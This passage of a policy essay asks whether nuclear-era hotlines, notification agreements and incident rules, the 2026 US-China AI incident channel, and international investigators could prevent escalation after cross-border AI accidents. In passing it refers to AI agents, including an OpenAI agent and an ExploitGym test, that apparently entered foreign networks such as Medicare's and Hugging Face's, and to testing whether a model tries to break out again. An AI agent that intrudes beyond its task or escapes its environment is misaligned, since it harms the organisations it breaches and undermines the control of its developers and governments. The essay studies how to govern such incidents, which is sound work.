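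| 1989 | Dangerous Military Activities Agreement | Avoid four risky activities and settle incidents without force |

### The hotline and the risk reduction centres

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) describes Kennedy's advisers basing decisions on two contradictory letters and guesses about what Moscow wanted. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, originally a teletype link, opened in August 1963.

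Leaders can use the hotline however they like, or not at all. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, American and Soviet leaders exchanged twenty messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. In one, the Soviets warned of a clash that could lead to "a grave catastrophe", and President Johnson responded by moving a fleet closer to Syria. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser, used the hotline to pressure Moscow over the war between India and Pakistan.

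The risk reduction centres do much more routine work, which is probably an advantage. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had wanted them to help manage crises, but the final agreement limited them mainly to passing on notices required by other treaties. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that staff test the line every two hours. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States and Russia exchanged 2,073 notices, almost six a day, under New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons.

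Officials can also send unscheduled messages through the centres. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on higher alert while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Norway notified the Russian foreign ministry about its 1995 research rocket, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it would have reached them if Norway had sent it through the Russian centre, which is part of the defence ministry. They concede that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented nuclear escalation.

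OpenAI had a similar problem with addresses when it sent its warning about the Australian breach to an inbox for public tips.

### Giving notice of accidents and launches

The 1971 agreement came out of talks on limiting nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* requires each side to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The owner of the weapon must try to make it harmless. Each side must also tell the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of war. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side may ask for information.

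A US-Soviet protocol signed in 1976 shortened the most urgent messages to a code word and a number. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* includes all six of these messages. The sender used "ATOM 111" to report a possible accidental detonation. "ATOM 555" meant that the sender had detected an unexplained nuclear incident and wanted an urgent explanation. "ATOM 666" meant that such an incident had occurred and details would follow. A government that received a request for clarification had to urgently send what it knew. The protocol may have been secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

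In October 1986, an explosion in a missile tube crippled the Soviet submarine K-219 near Bermuda, with about 30 nuclear warheads on board. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, informed President Reagan two hours before the Soviet news agency reported the accident, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. He said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental launch. The negotiators of the 1971 agreement had wanted this sort of message, but it is not clear that the agreement prompted it. Reagan gave another explanation in his diary, writing "Seems Chernobyl had an effect," as quoted in Bernews' *Kremlin Files Shed New Light On Sub Disaster* (2019). Six months earlier, the Soviet government had been slow to admit the nuclear disaster there.

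A message also achieves little if the recipient distrusts the sender's motives. The Soviet ambassador delivered Brezhnev's complaint about the American false alarm of November 1979 four days after the alarm, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, William Odom, the White House military aide, dismissed the complaint as "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign".

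The 1988 launch agreement leaves less room for judgement. The 1971 agreement required notice only of launches that would leave a country's territory in the other's direction. Since 1988 each side has had to announce any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, found no reported disruptions and saw signs that both countries were still complying after New START expired in February 2026. Russia even notified Washington in 2024 before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine.

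In June 2000 the two governments agreed to a more ambitious plan, a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work around the clock, sharing data from both countries' early-warning systems. If one system showed an attack, staff could have checked it against the other. The centre never opened. The two sides argued over funding, taxes and legal liability, and Russia objected to American missile defences. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries tend to last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. A plan for American and Chinese officials to examine AI developers' logs together would be more like the joint centre than like an agreement to give notice of launches.

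### Rules for encounters

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and aircraft flew dangerously close to ships. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while flying low past an American aircraft carrier off Norway. The Incidents at Sea Agreement sets rules for commanders in such encounters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, commanders may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges, and surveillance ships must keep a safe distance. Complaints go through naval attachés, and officers from both navies meet every year to review them.

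The 1989 agreement extended this approach to other military activities in peacetime. It covers entering the other country's territory unintentionally or in an emergency, using lasers harmfully, hampering the other side in zones marked for special caution, and harmfully interfering with its military command networks. The two sides must resolve any resulting incident without threatening or using force.

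Those provisions on unintended entry and interference fit an AI accident better than anything in the nuclear agreements. The 1989 agreement was written for soldiers, aircraft and radio jamming, but it might also cover an army's AI agent that strayed into the other side's command network. It applies only to armed forces, so it would not cover a private company's agent.

### Rewriting the 1971 duty for AI

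An AI version of the duty to notify might begin like this:

> Each government will notify the other at once if an AI agent from its territory has entered the other's computer systems, by accident or for unexplained reasons, in a way that could lead to armed conflict. The notifying government will do all it can to stop the agent without causing damage.

The first difficulty is deciding what to report. A possible nuclear detonation is rare and obviously serious, but AI incidents are already common. If governments reported every incident, an important notice could get lost among trivial ones. If they reported only incidents that might lead to conflict, each would have to guess how the other would react. The clause could instead list the networks it covers, such as those of hospitals, utilities, armed forces and government departments.

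Agreements that list the events they cover can leave gaps. India and Pakistan have one agreement on announcing ballistic missile tests, which doesn't cover cruise missiles, and another on nuclear weapons accidents. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later, according to Alberque and colleagues. Some Pakistani leaders still maintain that the launch was deliberate.

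Private ownership causes a bigger problem. In 1971 both governments owned their nuclear weapons and had officers guarding them. Washington doesn't run OpenAI's agents, so it can report only what the company tells it, and it may hear nothing if the agent runs on a downloaded model. Which government should report may also be unclear, since a Chinese model can run on a server in Singapore for a customer in Texas. Private ownership also makes an agent harder to stop, because a company can cut off a model that it hosts but not a copy on somebody else's machine.

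A requirement to report an incident "at once" does little good if nobody notices the incident for weeks. The 1976 protocol contains one possible remedy. The side that had detected something could use "ATOM 555" to ask the other for an explanation. But the other side only had to send information it already had. After an AI accident, that side's government would often have none, so an agreement would also need to require it to search for information.

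Secrecy is the hardest problem to fix. A message about a nuclear detonation reveals little, since the other side would probably detect the explosion, but a notice that an AI agent has broken into a ministry reveals what the model can do. A request for help can also tip off a guilty state. Governments could limit the first message to times, affected systems and whether the agent is still running, but that would not help if an intelligence agency had sent the agent and wanted to hide its spying.

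A second draft could deal with some of these problems:

> A government that finds an unexplained AI agent in a listed network may ask the other government for information. That government will have developers on its territory search their records. It will reply within 48 hours and continue the search if necessary. If a developer reports such an incident first, its government will pass the report on without waiting for a request. Neither government admits or assigns blame by sending a message under this agreement.

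In the Australian case, nobody would have sent a request, because nobody had noticed the agent. But if OpenAI had told the US government as soon as it logged the incident, and the US government had passed the report on, the Australian government would have heard weeks earlier. This draft therefore works only if each country also has a law requiring its companies to report and search.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

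In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. They were concerned with military drones and other autonomous vehicles that meet a rival's forces in disputed areas. A human commander can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but Horowitz and Scharre argued that a machine will follow its programming even when the result no longer makes sense.

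The proposed agreement would set rules for how autonomous military machines behave near each other, especially at sea and in the air. Governments might also share information about planned deployments in disputed areas and set up a military hotline for incidents. Other countries can see whether a drone keeps its distance, even though inspectors cannot easily check its code. The best rules would be ones that no country gains by breaking. For example, if every country declared that its autonomous ships would fire only when fired upon, none would have a reason to shoot first unless it wanted a fight.

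Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that rules fail when breaking them brings an advantage. Before the First World War, the law required warships to follow certain procedures before sinking merchant ships. Submarines could follow these procedures only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare.

The idea has developed slowly. A philanthropic fund gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. One participant in the resulting workshop guessed that people had spent more hours on such measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) focused on uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. Horowitz proposed an incidents agreement again in 2026, noting that sixty countries had endorsed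 a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

None of these versions would have covered the OpenAI cases, which involved a private company's software and no military vehicle. Other governments also can't watch an agent inside a computer network as they can watch a drone at sea. But governments could usefully adapt the ban on mock attacks to tests like ExploitGym, which was meant to be a simulated attack, by agreeing that developers must keep them off networks connected to the internet.

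### Did the agreements reduce the danger?

Sceptics can argue that better relations produced the agreements, and that the agreements themselves did little to reduce the danger. The United States proposed talks on naval incidents in March 1968, but Moscow accepted only in November 1970, and the two sides signed an agreement at President Nixon's Moscow summit in 1972. A 1979 treaty would have required more launch notices, but President Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Reagan proposed launch notices again in 1982, but the two sides agreed on them only after Gorbachev came to power.

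The agreements seem to have done more than reflect good relations, however, because the one on incidents at sea kept working after relations worsened. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained that Soviet forces had broken the rules at sea six times in eight days around one ship, the *Harlan County*. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to raise such violations, and the delegation went to Moscow, though it declined the more lavish social events.

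The reviews also changed what crews did. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that the Soviets had stopped some kinds of harassment after American complaints, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations had been poor for several years by then, so a thaw can't easily explain the fall. But Lehman ran one of the two navies and had an interest in calling the agreement a success. Winkler mentions that the Soviet navy had adopted a strategy of protecting its missile submarines closer to home, which may have reduced encounters.

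The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. They signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued. Pedrozo (2012) quotes an objection to a special agreement with China on incidents at sea, which is that ordinary maritime rules should be enough and that saying two navies need more "almost defines the type of relationship". China has had a launch-notification agreement with Russia since 2009 but has resisted a formal one with the United States, partly because it worries about revealing intelligence. Still, it notified the United States before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024.

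Both views are probably partly right. Governments usually need a thaw to sign an agreement, but officers and technicians can keep following it after the thaw ends, particularly if it involves small, regular tasks. There is fairly good evidence that these agreements changed behaviour at sea, but much weaker evidence that they prevented a war. Peace after an accident doesn't prove that an agreement worked. Pakistan, for example, did not retaliate for the missile India accidentally fired in 2022, even though India had not used its hotlines.

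## Would a hotline for AI incidents work?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Governments have been opening similar lines for cyber incidents since 2013. Those lines were fairly easy to set up, but few have a public record of use in a serious dispute. Calls on other lines between the same rivals have gone unanswered at some of the tensest moments.

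Diplomats call such hotlines *confidence-building measures*. In *AI and International Security*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas describes these measures as flexible tools for reducing ambiguity and mistrust between states or preventing escalation. Puscas also warns that an AI malfunction can quickly lead states to miscalculate.

### Lines for cyber incidents

In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three communication links between their governments. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malware that seemed to come from the other's territory. The nuclear risk reduction centres would carry formal questions about serious cyber incidents. The White House's cybersecurity coordinator got a direct phone line to a senior official at Russia's Security Council.

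The best-documented use came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. Through the nuclear centres, the Obama administration told Moscow that it had detected malicious activity from servers in Russia against American election systems, and that interference would be unacceptable. Russia confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, with a denial. It is hard to say whether the message changed anything. In April 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, a Russian security official said that Washington had closed its channel with Moscow on cybersecurity. The nuclear centres kept exchanging arms control notices that year, which suggests that routine traffic helps keep a line open.

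The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia, adopted 11 voluntary cyber measures in December 2013 and five more in March 2016. Members name a contact point for cyber incidents, and they can hold consultations to reduce the risk of misperception and conflict. Officials test the contact list regularly. There is much less public evidence that members have used the consultations to calm a real dispute, although successful private talks would leave little public record.

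China and the United States set up their own cyber hotline at the September 2015 summit where Xi Jinping promised to stop commercial hacking. They agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and the hotline was for resolving problems with those requests. In October 2017 the two governments said they would keep using it for urgent incidents. The regular talks around it then lapsed, and neither side has published an account of how the hotline was used. It was meant for police matters such as fraud and theft, so it may have worked well enough without outsiders hearing about it.

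The newest of these arrangements is a UN directory that opened in May 2024. More than 100 countries have joined, and each can list a diplomatic contact and a technical one. After an AI accident, a victim would need both, because an engineer can recognise a stolen password but can't promise that a government won't expel an ambassador. The directory gives governments someone to contact, but it doesn't require that person to investigate.

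### When nobody answers

On 4 February 2023, soon after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

American officials had struggled to reach Beijing before. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that the couple of times Washington had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.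 High-level military contact resumed only after a summit in November 2023.

There are several plausible reasons why China leaves crisis calls unanswered. Beijing uses silence as a protest. Some Chinese officials also think reliable crisis lines would encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast. And Chinese officers probably need approval from the party leadership before saying anything of substance, which takes time.

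Slow approval to answer the hotline matters least for an AI accident. A line that takes a day to answer would be useless in a missile attack, but it would be fast enough for dealing with most thefts of files. Refusing to answer in protest is a much bigger problem, because a government would be most likely to do that when it is angry, as it will be if it believes an American AI system has attacked it.

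Calls do sometimes get through. In October 2020, intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack before the American election. General Milley phoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and told him none was coming.

### The September agreement

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the AI channel to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

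The White House announced a deal late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly the same.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
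| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |

President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", so the first two differences are probably cosmetic. They could still cause trouble if a fairly weak agent did serious damage and someone argued that it was not "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) added that it was unclear what sort of notice each side would give.

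The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. China's one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A working military line would give officials a second route if the AI channel failed, but events in 2022 suggest Beijing might suspend the military line first.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let each country promptly warn the other if one of its own models was involved in something serious, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel, what the threshold for an alert would be or what should happen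 after one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) that China's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go further than a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It could slow a mistaken retaliation, but it would not stop a private company's AI agent from causing the accident.

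It isn't clear whether the promised dialogue has taken place. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the "next exchange" to mean the Shenzhen meeting itself, in which case it has. The governments may instead have meant a separate session of experts, but by early December neither had publicly reported one or announced that the channel was open. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

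### What the channel still has to settle

| Question | What officials have said | A workable answer |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | A "serious" one | Any unexplained AI agent in a sensitive network |
| Who answers? | Nothing | A technical office with staff on duty day and night |
| How fast? | Quickly | Acknowledgement within an hour, first facts within two days |
| What evidence do they share? | Nothing | Times, affected systems and traces of stolen passwords |
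| How do companies feed in? | Nothing | A legal duty to report, and to search when asked |

Bessent's November description covers only alerts from the country whose model was involved. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim noticed first, so countries also need to be able to use the channel to ask questions. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could misread a technical event as an attack.

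Bessent and He, who discussed the proposal in New York, are economic officials. That may have helped them reach a deal, but neither man's staff would normally be the first to examine an intrusion. The office that answers the hotline needs engineers who can read logs, and it needs a quick way to reach someone senior. It also needs regular work. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. If the two offices exchanged a test message every day, they would at least discover a wrong number before a crisis.

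A hotline should have separate deadlines for acknowledging a message and answering it. In 2016 Moscow acknowledged a message within a day but did not answer it until the answer was no longer useful. After an AI accident, a quick reply of "we have asked our companies and do not know yet" would help somewhat, because it would give the victim's ministers a reason to wait.

Sharing evidence is harder because neither side wants to show the other its networks. Victims can partly avoid this problem by using a *hash*, a short code that a standard formula computes from a piece of data. The same access key always produces the same hash, so a victim could send the hashes of its stolen keys, and developers could hash the credentials in their own logs and look for a match. Nobody can realistically work out a long random key from its hash. Short passwords are less safe because an opponent can compute the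 hashes of millions of likely ones.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, suggested at an event there in October beginning with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also wanted a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, did not think arms control was a suitable model yet, partly because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

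Companies are the weakest part of the arrangement, because the hotline connects two governments but the logs belong to developers. In the United States, the main bills that would require developers to report incidents promptly to the federal government have not passed. In China, a 2021 data security law bars organisations from giving data stored in the country to foreign police or courts without official approval, so a Chinese developer could not send its logs to the FBI on its own. The government would have to approve the transfer or pass on a summary, which American analysts might not believe.

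Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. It commits AI developers as well as governments to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A company could take 29 days to share an alert and still keep its promise. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the Call does little to prevent a mistake between the United States and China, where it would be most dangerous. The Call could be quite useful between friendly governments, since the delay in the Australian case came more from poor procedure than from distrust.

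### Lies, and the cost of calling

Officials can lie over a hotline. On the night of 7 February 2018, several hundred fighters advanced on a post in eastern Syria where American soldiers were stationed. American officers used the line meant to keep American and Russian forces apart to ask whether the fighters were Russian. The Russian officers said they were not. American aircraft and artillery then killed about 100 of the attackers, by early American estimates, and Russian mercenaries were among the dead.

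The Russian officers may have lied, or they may not have known what a private military company was doing. A government could likewise give a false answer because it didn't know that one of its AI companies had lost control of an agent. The answer in Syria led to deaths, but it also let both governments treat the clash as something other than a battle between their armies, and the clash did not escalate.

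A channel can still be useful after it has carried false messages. Before the Cuban missile crisis, Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who carried private messages to Robert Kennedy, passed on Moscow's assurance that it was sending Cuba only defensive weapons. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave a similar assurance. Moscow had apparently told neither man about the missiles. The Kennedys stopped relying on Bolshakov, but Robert Kennedy's talks with Dobrynin helped to end the crisis.

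A message's credibility also depends on when it arrives. A claim of accident is weak evidence if it comes only after an accusation, but much stronger if it alerts the victim to an intrusion they had not yet noticed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of such intrusions are state operations and 40% are accidents. Governments report 40% of the accidents without being asked, and also report 2% of their operations this way, falsely calling them accidents. After an unprompted alert, the probability of an accident is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.012), or about 93%. Spies who expected to be caught could exploit this by reporting an accident first, so the victim should still ask for records.

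A government has the least reason to make the calls that would be most believable, because they reveal that a company lost control of its model and may reveal what the model can do. The victim may also ask for compensation. Calling can cause political trouble at home too. Some American politicians accused Milley of treason over his calls to Li, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has warned that talks with other countries must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

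Suppose that calling would do a government 5 units of harm and that a mistaken retaliation would do it 100. If the victim discovers the intrusion by itself, there is a 50% chance that it will blame the government and retaliate, and a call would prevent this. If the probability of discovery is d, the expected harm from keeping quiet is d × 0.5 × 100, or 50d. A government that considers only its own interests will call if 50d is greater than 5, so d must be above 10%. It will call about an intrusion that the victim has a 40% chance of noticing, but not about one with a 5% chance.

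If the harm to the government from making a call fell from 5 to 2, the threshold would fall to 4%, and the government would then report the first intrusion too. An agreement that giving notice is not an admission of fault would help, as would a promise to keep the notice confidential for a few weeks. A legal duty to pass on every qualifying report from a company might help more, because officials would no longer have to decide whether to make an embarrassing disclosure. The governments could practise with incidents that are already public, as Chan suggested. A formal American notice to Beijing about the Hugging Face intrusion would reveal nothing new and would show whether anyone answers.

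## Would an independent investigator be believed?

A government that suspects another of an attack is unlikely to believe that government or its companies if they say an AI agent escaped by accident, but it might believe an outside investigator. Since 2014 several groups have proposed an international body to investigate serious intrusions and report who was responsible. Nobody has created one, but international teams have investigated poison gas attacks, a sunken warship and the shooting down of airliners, and those cases offer some evidence of how governments react to such findings.

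### Three designs

*Confidence-Building Measures in Cyberspace* (Healey, Mallery and colleagues, 2014), an Atlantic Council report, proposed a council that would seek agreement on which state was behind an illegal cyber campaign. Microsoft's *Enabling progress on cybersecurity norms* (2016) called for an organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study that Microsoft paid for, designed a consortium that would exclude governments.

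| Proposal | Members | Basis for a finding | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, 2014 | Include governments | Consensus | To settle disputes, and possibly to enforce the result |
| Agency, 2016 | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | Technical analysis and peer review | To publish some findings |
| Consortium, 2017 | 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research groups | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority | To publish every finding, but not to punish anyone |

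Microsoft's experts would study the attackers' methods and the traces they left, using evidence from governments and companies. The company wanted every permanent member of the UN Security Council represented, which would put American, Chinese and Russian experts in the same organisation. Even so, it expected governments to be reluctant.

Davis and colleagues excluded governments from the consortium because governments often rely on evidence they won't publish, accuse others for political purposes, and would steer investigators away from cases that might expose their own operations. The consortium would get much of its evidence from the victim's computers. A small team, often fewer than ten people, would investigate, and other members would look for faults in its conclusions. The parties concerned could respond before publication.

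Neither Microsoft nor Davis and colleagues set a fixed standard of proof. The consortium would give a confidence level for each finding and admit when it could not solve a case without government intelligence.

Companies aren't neutral either. Davis and colleagues list possible members including Kaspersky and Huawei, which the American government distrusts, and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. They hope that a varied enough membership would limit any one government's influence.

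A more serious problem for AI accidents is that only the victim could request an investigation. A wrongly accused state would have the most to gain from one, but it would have to wait for its accuser to request one.

### How governments received real findings

| Incident | Finding | Time taken | Reply of the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean warship *Cheonan*, 2010 | A North Korean torpedo sank it | 55 days | Denial |
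| Flight MH17, 2014 | The missile came from Russia | 26 months | Denial, with several rival explanations |
| Khan Shaykhun, Syria, 2017 | The Syrian government released sarin | 205 days | Denial |
| Douma, Syria, 2018 | The Syrian air force dropped chlorine | 57 months | Denial |

The Syrian inquiries had the strongest institutional backing. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees a treaty that Syria had joined, and in 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who was using chemical weapons. The team could not safely visit Khan Shaykhun, but laboratory tests linked the sarin used there to Syria's own stockpile. The team had also blamed the Islamic State group for mustard gas attacks, which made it harder to dismiss as a tool of the government's enemies.

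Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the Khan Shaykhun finding and used its veto three times in late 2017 to stop the Security Council from extending the team's mandate. The OPCW's members then voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. Its new team had to find "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court's. Two former inspectors disputed the OPCW's earlier work on Douma, and Russia used their objections to attack it.

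A missile destroyed the Malaysian airliner MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The criminal investigators came from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine. They published intercepted phone calls, photographs and videos that outsiders could examine. Davis and colleagues point out that Bellingcat's volunteer researchers used public material to make the findings more precise. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence and acquitted a fourth, so it did not accept everything the prosecutors said.

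Russia complained that Ukraine, which it blamed for the crash, was on the team while Russia was not. The objection was reasonable, but including Russia might not have helped, because Russia had a representative in a separate Dutch air-safety inquiry and rejected those findings too.

Davis and colleagues thought that the MH17 and *Cheonan* findings had won general acceptance. They were right about MH17, and in 2025 both the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia. But they overstated the acceptance of the *Cheonan* findings, since the Security Council, where China and Russia have vetoes, condemned the attack in July 2010 without naming North Korea.

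### When the finding is an accident

These investigators had to persuade the world that a government was guilty, whereas an investigator of an AI accident would have to persuade an angry victim that the government it suspects is innocent. There are closer precedents in aviation.

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the inquiry. The countries where the plane was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can each send a representative, and the manufacturer's engineers can advise. The inquiry's purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible.

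A similar rule for AI would have put Australia in charge of investigating the Medicare breach. The United States would have sent a representative, and OpenAI's engineers would have advised. The victim is more likely to believe a finding that the incident was an accident if its own experts have examined the records.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing 269 people. The Soviet government said the plane had been spying, and it hid the flight recorders for years after its divers secretly recovered them. After Russia handed over the tapes, ICAO concluded in 1993 that the crew had strayed by mistake, probably because they had left the autopilot in the wrong mode.

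A state can also lose credibility by investigating itself. In January 2020 Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people, and admitted it only after three days of denials. Iran led the official inquiry, which took 14 months and blamed an air-defence operator's error. Ukraine accused Iran of hiding the true causes. A Canadian team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, although it held senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that led to it. Iran was probably telling the truth when it called the attack a mistake, but its early lies and its control of the inquiry made people doubt it.

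An investigator independent of the suspected state may still not be believed, because a finding of accident can suit every government involved. The suspect escapes blame, the victim doesn't have to retaliate and its allies don't have to take sides. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship *Liberty*, killing 34 of the crew, and Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. An American naval inquiry agreed after about a week, and the two governments remained close. Many survivors never accepted the explanation, and neither did Dean Rusk, the secretary of state at the time. They may have been wrong, but a quick inquiry with a convenient result did little to convince them.

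UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that AI must not become "a convenient alibi", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was talking about AI in war, but the warning applies here too.

Political pressure could make an investigator's finding of an accident much weaker evidence. In an invented example, analysts think there is a 60% chance that a state ordered an intrusion and a 40% chance that it was an accident. A neutral investigator would report an accident after 90% of real accidents and, wrongly, after 10% of state operations. If it reports an accident, the probability of one rises to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%. If pressure from governments leads the investigator to call half of all state operations accidents, the same finding raises the probability only to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.30),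 or about 55%. A finding of a deliberate attack from the pressured investigator would still be convincing, because it would go against that pressure.

### Getting into the company's records

MH17's investigators could use pictures that passers-by had taken of the missile launcher. An AI agent leaves no comparable public evidence, and the victim's computers hold only part of the evidence. So the RAND consortium would have had a thorough account of what happened at Hugging Face, but no right to information from OpenAI about why it happened.

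*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give investigators access to these records and to the system itself. Investigators could then give the same model the same task in a sealed environment. If it tried to break out again without being told to, the accident explanation would be much stronger.

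Companies and governments have good reasons to resist an independent investigation. The logs may contain customers' data and unpatched software flaws that the agent found, and testing the model would show what it can do. OpenAI would not want a competitor's engineers to see this, and the US government would not want Chinese engineers to see it. The Chinese government would likewise object to Americans investigating inside a Chinese AI company.

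Investigators could reduce these risks by working on the company's premises and publishing only the extracts that support their conclusions. Aviation authorities similarly restrict the release of cockpit recordings. A developer could also send a neutral body a hash of each day's logs. Investigators could later use the hash to check that nobody had altered the logs since, although it wouldn't show whether the logs had been complete to begin with.

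Outside investigators currently depend largely on companies' goodwill. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the British research organisation GovAI, describes the investigations after the Hugging Face breach as limited and voluntary. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says that methods for analysing AI incidents are still at an early stage, and that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk.

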